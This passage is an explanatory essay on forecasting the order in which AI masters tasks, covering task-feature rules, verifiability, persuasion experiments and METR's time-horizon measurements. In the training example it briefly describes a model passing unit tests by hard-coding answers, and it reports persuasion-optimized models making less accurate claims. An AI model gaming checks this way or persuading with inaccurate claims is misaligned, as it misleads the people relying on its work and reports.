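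Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb developed a similar idea in their book *Prediction Machines* (2018). They argued that AI makes prediction cheaper, so AI will spread wherever people can use more predictions. But this doesn't help us work out which tasks AI will master first if "prediction" includes everything a language model does by predicting the next word. Proving theorems and writing poems would then count as prediction, and so would nearly every other task.

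The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published a more detailed checklist in *Science* in 2017. They judged machine learning suited to tasks with well-defined inputs and outputs, many digital examples and clear feedback, and unsuited to tasks that needed dexterity, long chains of reasoning from background knowledge, or provably correct answers. Research mathematics needs both long chains of reasoning and provably correct answers, yet GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's research-level problems nine years later. Mathematics also gives very clear feedback, but the checklist did not weight its criteria, so a reader in 2017 could not have known that feedback would matter more than the long reasoning.

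### Exposure to language models

After ChatGPT appeared, researchers began rating tasks by their "exposure" to language models. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a worker needs for it without loss of quality. Both people and GPT-4 rated the tasks. The paper estimated that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half.

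A task can be rated as exposed to AI even if AI has not mastered it. A lawyer who uses a model to draft a contract in half the time still has to read the draft, and the rating would be the same whether the model's remaining errors were trivial or ruinous. The rating also describes the models that the raters had in mind, so it is a poor forecast of what later models will do.

Some economists have used such a list as a forecast anyway. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) criticizes economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of how much AI will add to economic output in ten years. In this estimate, about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, are exposed to AI, and companies would find it worthwhile to automate about 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. If automation makes each of these about 18% more productive, the total gain is about 0.8%. If models learned new tasks and the exposed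 share rose to 60%, the gain would be 2.4%. The result depends heavily on which tasks AI will master, but the calculation assumes that the set of exposed tasks won't change.

Erdil's general criticism is that people who make such rules expect the tasks AI masters next to look like the ones it can already do. He notes that Ng's table doesn't mention programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions. This is a little hard on Ng, whose article was about what AI could do "right now", and also on Frey and Osborne. Erdil quotes them as saying that computers depend on a programmer's rules for every contingency, but they also argued that machine learning was bringing unscripted work such as driving within reach.

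Still, the criticism is mostly right. The claims that AI needed explicit rules, could make only one-second judgments and couldn't reason at length all came from the methods of the time, and each failed when the methods changed. Clear criteria for success have lasted better as a predictor. Frey and Osborne thought computers would do well where people could measure success and readily evaluate it, and Brynjolfsson and Mitchell asked for clear feedback. Erdil agrees that clear criteria may matter, but gives a different reason, that developers can use them to train a model.

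### Predicting failures from ordinary text

If the method determines what is easy, a forecaster might do better to start from how developers train current models. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this for language models in *Embers of Autoregression*. "Autoregression" means predicting the next word from the words before it. The researchers asked what habits this training would leave in a system that people then use for something else. They compare these habits to human back pain, which may come partly from walking upright with a body that evolved for four legs.

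They predicted that a model would do better when the task is common in internet text or the correct answer is a likely piece of text, and somewhat better when the input is likely. These predictions are surprising for tasks where probability shouldn't matter, such as multiplication. A pocket calculator multiplies rare numbers as reliably as common ones.

The main example is the shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". Decoding means counting back, and the procedure is the same for every shift and message. But a shift of 13 is about 60 times as common in internet text as a shift of 2, because people in online forums use it to hide spoilers.

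To vary the probability of the answer, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site and used another model to replace some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length, producing sentences like "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Then they shuffled the words to make the least likely set. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. Its mistakes were often fluent. It decoded a sentence about something not being planned from the beginning, encoded with the rarer shift of 12, as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

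The researchers explain this with Bayes' rule, which says how to combine evidence with prior expectations:

P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right measures how well a possible answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common that answer is in text. If the model's decoding were perfect, only the correct answer would fit, and the second factor wouldn't matter. But suppose its decoding is imperfect, so that it rates the correct answer as fitting only nine times as well as a wrong one, and the wrong one is 20 times as common. The products are then in the ratio 9 to 20, so the model gives the wrong answer a higher probability.

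The same pattern appeared in other tasks. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the correct output was a likely sentence and 53% when it was not. It was much more reliable at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. McCoy's team chose tasks on which the models would make mistakes, so the scores don't measure general ability. They claimed that some tasks are harder than others for these models, not that any are impossible.

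### What reasoning models changed

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought. It did far better than the earlier models on rare versions of tasks, often about as well as it did on common ones. But its accuracy still depended on the probability of the answer. On shift ciphers, it rose from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

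Some of the gaps between common and rare tasks had disappeared only because the tests had become too easy. When the researchers made sorting harder by using words that all began with the same letter, o1 did worse at reverse alphabetical order than at alphabetical order. In another test, o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), but it wrote much more reasoning. Mastery also depends on how much reasoning a task takes, so AI can still master the rarer task later even when accuracy is the same.

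The effect has weakened as models have improved, so the 2024 figures may not describe current ones. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a way of writing better instructions for models and found larger gains on uncommon shifts than on common ones. The method also improved the results of weaker reasoning models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, so those models were still making mistakes on this simple cipher.

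Probability predicts the order of AI capabilities best within one kind of task. It fits the gap between AI's performance in Python and in obscure languages on EsoLang-Bench. It would not have predicted that AI would solve FrontierMath's research problems before it could count eggs in a picture, because mathematicians wrote those problems to be new. McCoy and colleagues themselves say that a full analysis must consider every kind of training a system has had. For recent models, that includes a great deal of automatically graded practice.

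### How a checker teaches a model

The AI researcher Jason Wei turned this into a general rule in his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. The asymmetry is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A sudoku may take an hour to solve and a moment to check, whereas adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Checking can also be harder. Proposing a diet takes seconds, but finding out whether it makes people healthier takes years.

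"Verifier's law" is Wei's claim that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions for verifiability. People should agree on what a good answer is. A computer should be able to check an answer in seconds and check many answers at once. The result should closely match the real quality of the answer, and the check should rank answers from better to worse instead of only passing or failing them.

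In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI, explains the same idea in terms of practice. A model can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic score. Karpathy accepts that in the 1980s the best predictor of whether a task would be automated was whether a programmer could specify its steps, as Autor's rule implies. He thinks verifiability is now the better predictor because developers specify a goal and let training find the steps. In a review of 2025 that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy names reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the year's main new stage of training.

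A checker helps with this training. Suppose that in one round a developer asks a model to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The developer has unit tests, small programs that run the function on particular lists and compare its results with the right answers.

1. The model writes eight versions of the function.
2. A computer runs the tests. Two versions pass and score 1, and six fail and score 0.
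3. The average score is 0.25, so each passing version is 0.75 above average and each failing version is 0.25 below.
4. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the words of the passing versions more likely and those of the failing versions less likely.
5. The model tries again, on this problem or another one.

The model has to succeed sometimes, though nobody has to show it a correct function or explain its mistakes. If all eight versions fail, each one scores exactly average and the model learns nothing from the round. If it succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts, eight attempts have less than a 1% chance of including a success, while 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance. A computer running a one-second test could check 1,000 attempts in 17 minutes, but a human judge who needed a month for each would take 83 years.

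The example also shows why a check must match real quality. If the unit tests try only three lists, the model can pass by writing code that stores the answers to those three. Training then makes both this code and a real solution more likely, because both pass the tests.

Developers can sometimes make a task easier to verify before training starts, for example by providing an answer key for competition mathematics or good test cases for programming. Verifiability therefore depends partly on how much work people have put into building checkers, and a forecaster has to predict that work as well.

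### Does verifiability fit the record?

Mathematics and programming are the best evidence for the rule, since AI has improved quickly at both and computers can check much of the work. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes and tests solutions. It can work on puzzles that meet all five of his conditions, such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones. He expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

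Wei also points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has already solved most of them. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as he notes, benchmarks that are hard to check are unlikely to become popular. If nearly all popular benchmarks are verifiable, nearly all the solved ones will be too, whether or not verifiability made them easier. A fair test needs tasks without a checker, which researchers seldom score.

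The rule is also recent. Models were already improving quickly at mathematics and code when Wei and Karpathy wrote, and that progress inspired their rule, so it fits the methods of its day, as the earlier rules did. Only the continued progress since then counts as a successful prediction.

AI has been slow to master some verifiable tasks. In Angry Birds, a program can restart a level thousands of times and receive an exact score, yet AI had not met the milestone for that game by 2023, perhaps only because the leading laboratories weren't interested. AI's difficulty with counting objects in pictures is harder to explain. A developer can generate a million pictures of eggs and record the number in each, but GPT-6 Astra still counts worse than people do. Developers may not have trained for it much, or practice on artificial pictures may not carry over to photographs.

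Open problems show the limit more clearly. Lean can check a proof of any conjecture in *FrontierMath Erdős*, but GPT-6 Astra solved only two. A checker doesn't help until the model finds a proof. Wei's law covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", and nobody knows beforehand whether a famous conjecture meets that condition.

### Persuasion without a checker

Persuasion is a hard case for a list of task features because AI has become very good at it, even though no computer can confirm in a second that a person has changed their mind. Autor's rule classed selling as nonroutine, and persuasion was one of the features that Frey and Osborne thought would protect a job.

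*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared commercial models with several groups of people. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

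The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and members of the public by 8.2. In a later experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence.

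Nobody had trained these models for the experiment. The researchers instructed them to persuade by providing information or, for the donations, by explaining what a gift would achieve. In Karpathy's account, skill at a task without a checker has to come from imitation or from abilities that happen to carry over from other training. His rule therefore allows for AI to be persuasive, but nobody could have used it to predict this result.

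AI's advantage came from writing more and faster, which is not on any of the lists. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had since received coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. The limit also cut AI's factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of people and models, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, although a correlation between 13 group averages can't prove that the claims caused the differences.

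These results apply to text conversations between strangers, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. A salesperson who has known a client for years may do better, and so may a canvasser who talks to people face to face. The effects also faded among the participants who answered a later survey, typically ten months after the conversation. AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders fell from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4.

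### Building a checker for opinions

A defender of verifiability could say that persuasion can be checked, though poorly. Researchers can survey people before and after a conversation and train a model to predict the result. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this with 56,283 conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Their "reward model" estimated how much each possible reply would change the listener's belief. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model chose one.

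Using a learned checker added 2.3 percentage points to the persuasiveness of two open models. It raised the smaller model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. The leading commercial models gained an average of 0.6 points. Telling models to provide facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive, added about 2.3 points without any checker. The learned checker therefore doesn't explain most of how persuasive the leading models already were.

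The 2025 experiments also show that when a check measures only part of what people want, improving that part can make the rest worse. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. An opinion survey scores a persuasive false claim as highly as an equally persuasive true one.

Developers can extend the same approach to other work by using one model to grade another. For a medical question, doctors might write a rubric of ten points, such as asking about allergies or recommending an urgent scan. A grading model then checks which points an answer covers, and an answer with seven of them gets a score of 0.7. This turns a vague judgment into a score that a computer can produce thousands of times an hour. But the grader may miss a dangerous error that isn't on the rubric, or give credit for a point that the answer mentions only to dismiss. These mistakes matter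 more as a developer does more training against the grader.

Rubrics might let verifiability explain AI's progress in medicine or law, but they also make the rule harder to test. If a task counts as verifiable whenever a model can score it, almost every task is verifiable and the rule no longer predicts an order. A forecaster could avoid this by measuring how often the grader agrees with experts and predicting that AI will master the tasks with the most agreement first.

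### Data and the cost of mistakes

AI's practice on a task depends on more than a score. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and Narayanan, who doubted Moravec's paradox, discuss two other features: how easily developers can collect data and how much harm a mistake does. Developers can generate as much data as they want from games and code, while a system that books travel has to deal with real airlines and customers. Narayanan finds AI tools that write research reports more useful than ones that shop online, because a bad paragraph does less harm than a wrong purchase.

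AI is slower to take on tasks where mistakes are serious, for two reasons. Training takes longer because few people want to use a system that is still learning, and the system has to be more reliable before anyone will adopt it. Both apply to driving, which may help explain why Waymo took so long to move from tests to a public service. Training a robot to fold laundry is also slow, though less so, because each attempt takes time and needs a machine. But a robot that drops a shirt can pick it up again, so it doesn't need to be as reliable.

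Cotra and Narayanan disagree about how long these features will hold AI back. Cotra asks whether models trained on games and code could apply their skills to messier work. Narayanan thinks much of the learning will have to happen inside real organisations, but agrees that good transfer from games, or very convincing simulations, would be evidence against his view. If skills transfer well, a forecaster can't predict when AI will master a task just from the data available for that task.

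For some tasks, the standard for success also changes as AI improves. Narayanan doubts that "running a successful company" is a fixed ability, because success means doing better than rivals who can use the same AI. Cotra mentions a proposal to measure progress by the share of live software problems that AI solves on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Once AI can solve one sort of problem, programmers will use it on every problem of that sort, so the problems still open will be the ones AI can't solve. The share it solves could then stay flat even as AI improves.

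### Four tasks under seven rules

The table applies the rules to four tasks: writing a function that comes with unit tests, diagnosing a patient from written notes, making a legal argument, and folding laundry. Some entries are debatable because most of the rules include no method for weighing one feature against another.

| Rule | Function with tests | Diagnosis from notes | Legal argument | Folding laundry |
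|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules (2003) | late | late | late | late |
| Bottlenecks (2013) | early | early | late | late |
| One second of thought (2016) | no forecast | no forecast | no forecast | no forecast |
| Machine-learning checklist (2017) | middle | early | late | late |
| Exposure to language models (2023) | early | early | early | late |
| Probability in text (2023) | early in common languages | early for common diseases | early for standard arguments | no forecast |
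| Verifiability (2025) | first | second | last | third |

Four tasks make six pairs, and a rule that gives both tasks in a pair the same grade doesn't predict which one AI will master first. The explicit-rules test orders none, because a programmer in 2003 could not have written out the steps for any of the four tasks. Exposure orders three pairs, the bottlenecks order four, and the 2017 checklist orders five. Only verifiability orders all six. It puts diagnosis second because hospital records often include a later, confirmed diagnosis to check the answer against. Laundry comes third because checking a folded shirt with a camera is possible but slow, and legal argument comes last because lawyers disagree about what makes a good one.

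Every rule that ranks the function and the laundry puts the function first. That was correct, since AI could write simple functions by 2021, but it doesn't help anyone choose between the rules because they all agree. Diagnosis and programming would be a better test, because the 2017 checklist puts diagnosis first, while the verifiability rule puts programming first.

The rules' predictions differ most for legal argument and laundry. The exposure rule predicts that AI will master legal argument before laundry, and the verifiability rule predicts the reverse. The persuasion experiments favour exposure, because AI learned to argue with strangers about policy before any robot was shown to fold clothes as fast as a shop employee. But the experiments are weak evidence about law. A judge has time to look up each citation, and an opposing lawyer is paid to find the false ones, so making 37 claims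 in a conversation might lose a case.

The two rules disagree partly because they reflect different ways of learning. A model can learn legal argument by imitating the many arguments in its training text, even if nobody can score its attempts. It can learn to write functions from both examples and practice. Laundry offers little of either, because text doesn't record how hands move and each attempt is slow. That could change if engineers can simulate cloth well enough for robots to practise in simulation. A forecaster who asked about both examples and practice would put laundry last of the four tasks, but would also expect AI to be good at counting eggs in a picture.

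## Do task length and past trends predict success?

A forecaster who uses a list of task features has to guess how much each feature matters. Task length avoids this problem because it puts every task on one scale. If AI masters short tasks before long ones, forecasters can predict the order by timing how long people take to do each task. METR developed the best-known measure of task length.

### How METR measures a time horizon

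A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model itself is usually several times faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking out a particular type of file from four file names, takes a person three seconds. One that takes eight hours is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

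The measurement has four steps.

1. METR hires professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
2. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time.
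4. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is 0 and the chance of success is 50%. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the average β as roughly 0.6, so doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed at 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes.

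### A trend that outgrew the tasks

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days over those six years, with a 95% confidence range of 166 to 240 days. METR (2026) repeated the analysis with a larger set of tasks and got 196 days for the whole period, but only 89 days for models released since 2024. About a month later, METR corrected a fitting mistake that had made recent models look somewhat better than they were, so the recent doubling time is probably a little longer than 89 days.

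In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it tracks the trend. It estimated the model's time horizon at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that are too long for the model and many that are not. Its longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and few are nearly that long. When a model solves almost every task, the 50% point falls at a length where METR has hardly any tasks, so one or two lucky results can move the estimate by hours.

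The same problem affected earlier results. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models' horizons grew from one hour to four during 2025, a range that contained only 14 of METR's tasks. A developer who happened to train on similar tasks could have raised its model's horizon a lot without making the model much better at anything else.

The human times are uncertain too, because METR often has only a few successful attempts at a task and sometimes none. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if all the human times were wrong by as much as one skilled person typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The trend is more reliable than any single horizon because a badly timed task affects all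 the models in the same direction. However, METR may have given its harder tasks to its more skilled people. If so, the long tasks are longer than they look, and the trend is wrong as well.

Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard each of 228 METR tasks was for 26 AI systems and compared this with how long the tasks took humans. Longer tasks were generally harder, but length made almost no difference between 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

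### Different horizons for different work

Task length would predict the order in which AI masters all tasks if a model had about the same horizon for every kind of work. METR tested this in 2025 by estimating horizons from nine existing benchmarks.

| Kind of work | 50% horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
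| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Driving (Tesla's software) | not comparable | about 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | none |

The figures are rough, because METR often had only a model's overall score and an estimate of how long people would take, but the differences are still too large to ignore. Inaccurate clicking may be one reason for the short horizons in computer use. Of the failures examined on one of the benchmarks, 75% involved clicking in the wrong place.

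To allow for these differences, a forecaster can use a separate horizon for each kind of work. Suppose the horizon is 100 minutes for programming and 2 minutes for using a computer, and both double every four months. AI should then reach 10-minute computer tasks in about 9 months, 16-hour programming tasks in 13 months and one-hour computer tasks in 20 months. The predicted order therefore depends on the kind of work as well as the length of the task. But this method requires a measured horizon for each kind of work, and METR notes that its benchmarks mostly leave out the key skills of management and nursing, the two most common well-paid jobs in the United States.

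For some work, length hardly matters. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its score would drop below 50% only for videos longer than about 16 hours. A question about a long film may depend on just one or two scenes, so answering it doesn't necessarily take more steps. Price was no better as a measure of difficulty on a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones.

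Even programming tasks of the same length can differ in how messy they are. Kwa and colleagues scored tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the model works or whether a mistake can use up a limited resource. Models did worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but their performance improved about as fast on both.

Length also depends on whom METR times. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make some real repairs to METR's software as the staff who maintained it. The models performed as METR would expect from the contractors' times, not the staff's. A two-hour horizon therefore means two hours of work for a capable newcomer. A task that takes an experienced employee two hours may be much further off, because if horizons double every seven months, they take 16 to 29 months to grow by a factor of 5 to 18.

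Some evidence from 2026 suggests that the gap between tidy tests and real work is growing. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. It finds that the length of real research tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. Employees may give better models harder work, which would hide some of the progress, but employees in other offices would do the same.

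METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment. In one of these tasks, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A forecaster would expect this result from the verifiability rule but not from task length alone.

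### A half-life for AI agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) suggests that longer tasks are harder because a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Similarly, a radioactive atom's chance of decaying in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted.

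Suppose a model has a chance *q* of getting through each minute without a fatal mistake. Its chance of finishing a task of *t* minutes is then *q* multiplied by itself *t* times, or *q*^*t*. If its 50% horizon is *H* minutes, *q*^*H* = 0.5, so

chance of success = 0.5^(*t*/*H*).

The horizon is the model's half-life. To find its 80% horizon, set the chance to 0.8 and solve for *t*:

*t*/*H* = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322.

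The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon for every model. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so a model that completes one day's work half the time will complete two days' work a quarter of the time. The 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, or less than two minutes for a model with a 50% horizon of two hours. If horizons double every seven months, models would reach a given length with 99% reliability about four years after reaching it with 50%.

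Ord thought this pattern would arise if a long task is a chain of steps that must all go right and models rarely recover from a mistake. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first paper, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From that, the half-life formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, which is within the margin of error.

The half-life model fits later AI models less well. On METR's original tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. If the half-life model were right, Opus 4.5 would fail about 6% of 27-minute tasks, rather than 20%. Other models also depart from the formula, as Kwa and colleagues had already found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, rather than the predicted three.

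### Why the short tasks go wrong

Opus 4.5 does worse on short tasks than the half-life model would predict from its results on long ones. Ord concluded in February 2026 that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. That would make sense if a model is most likely to fail at the beginning, when it has to work out what the user wants and set up its tools.

But the same pattern appears if the risk is constant within each task and some tasks are just riskier than others, a possibility that Ord had mentioned in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose 40% of tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and 60% have a half-life of 18 hours. A model would then succeed at

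- 0.4 × 0.5^(27/30) + 0.6 × 0.5^(27/1080) = 80% of 27-minute tasks, and
- 0.4 × 0.5^(289/30) + 0.6 × 0.5^(289/1080) = 50% of 289-minute tasks.

In these figures for Opus 4.5, the risk of failure never falls during any task. The model fails many short tasks because 40% of them are hard, and does well on long ones because the other 60% are easy at almost any length.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual METR curve is flat enough to be explained in this way whenever its 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. More data of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter, but running a model twice on the same task can help. If the risk is constant within each task, the chance of succeeding twice at tasks of one length equals the chance of succeeding once at tasks twice as long. In the example, the chance of two successes at 27 minutes and the chance of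 one success at 54 minutes are both 69%. If the risk falls during a task, two successes should be less likely than one success at twice the length.

Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no clear sign of falling risk for any model. For the five best models in the original data, two successes were more common than constant risk would predict, as would happen if the risk rose during a task. In METR's newer data, this result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The test also relies on assumptions that nobody can check with these data, including that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. If long tasks also contain harder ideas, a model could fail them more often without its risk rising as it works. To find out, researchers would need to test models on longer and shorter versions of the same task.

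There is better evidence that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and METR looked at its results on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours. The model always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of solving every task at the horizon, six attempts would all have the same result for only about 3% of tasks. Someone who knows only that a task takes people two hours therefore can't tell whether GPT-5 will solve it every time or never.

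### The time horizon of a calculator

Critics of the time horizon sometimes ask what it would be for a pocket calculator. A person multiplying on paper has to multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two two-digit numbers take four small multiplications and two four-digit numbers take 16. The calculator's success depends only on whether the answer fits on its display. With an eight-digit display, it can multiply 7,849 by 8,763, which takes a person minutes, but not 10,000 by 10,000, which takes a person a second. Researchers could still fit a logistic curve to its successes and failures and read off a horizon, but that horizon wouldn't help them predict which other multiplications the calculator can do.

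This shows that the time a task takes a person doesn't measure its difficulty for every machine. Human time may still be useful for language models, which learned largely from human writing and often work through a problem in steps similar to a person's. Whether it predicts their success has to be measured, and METR itself drops benchmarks on which the relationship between time and success is too weak.

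*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that tasks which take humans longer are also harder for AI. It estimated each task's difficulty for AI purely from which models had solved it, using a statistical method that places tasks and models on the same scale. It then compared these estimates with the time humans took. Among METR's tasks, difficulty for AI explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

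Liu's team used this relationship to estimate human times for other benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of computer-security puzzles from competitions, 92% of the estimates were between half and twice the first solvers' time. The team also found that the horizon doubled about every six months, close to METR's figure for the whole period. This support for METR's figure is partly independent, since the team used more benchmarks but set the scale with METR's human times.

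The 81% overstates how useful task length is for ranking tasks, because METR's tasks range from one second to 30 hours, and almost any measure would separate choosing a file from writing a day's worth of software. On Cybench the relationship explained only 45% of the variation. Liu and colleagues also left out every Cybench puzzle that no model had solved, because their method can't estimate how hard those puzzles are, yet they are the ones a forecaster would most like to rank. Nguyen and Fithian cite research from 2026 in which human time poorly predicted AI's success on a broad range of economically useful tasks that extended beyond software and similar work.

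### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

Before METR's work, researchers mostly tried to predict abilities from scale, meaning the size of a model and the computation used to train it. They knew roughly how much better a larger model would be at predicting text, but much less about what it would be able to do.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if small models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper lists dozens of examples, including arithmetic, in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply. If abilities really appear this way, nobody can predict the next one by looking at smaller models.

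Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps often come from the scoring. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit answer, and its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95% as models grow. The chance that all five are right goes from 3% to 33% to 77%. A scorer who counts correct digits sees gradual progress, which looks like a sudden new ability if only fully correct answers earn credit. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they found in BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss.

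People usually need the whole answer to be right, so the jump still matters. But a forecaster who tracks accuracy on individual digits has a chance of predicting it.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) predicted missing BIG-bench scores from models' other results and explained over 95% of the variation, though much of this was filling gaps between known results. Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, tried the harder task of predicting the scores of models trained with ten times as much computation. His forecasts of average scores on a group of difficult BIG-bench tasks were off by 6 percentage points, but his forecasts for individual tasks were off by 18. Errors on separate tasks partly cancel out in an average. Predicting which tasks AI will master first requires the less accurate individual forecasts.

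Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found one reason why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. As a model grows, it usually gives the correct answer a higher probability, but the score depends on whether that probability is higher than those of the listed wrong answers. If the correct answer rises from 2% to 4% while a wrong one rises from 1% to 5%, the model now gets the question wrong, even though it gives the correct answer twice the probability it did before. To predict the score, a forecaster also has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers.

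These disputes concern models that mostly learned by predicting text. Few people now forecast abilities from model size alone, but abilities are still hard to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed earlier results and found that performance improved predictably with scale in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could turn a smooth trend into an irregular one.

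Even averages can surprise people when the way AI improves changes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that METR's team found a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic on an index of many benchmarks, which the team had not expected. It also says that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Tasks that AI can't do at all

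Forecasters can extrapolate a trend only if they have some results to start from. In his March 2025 essay criticizing economists' lists of task features, Erdil argues that extrapolation works well for tasks AI can already partly do, but badly for tasks it can't do at all. For those, he would start from the resources a task requires.

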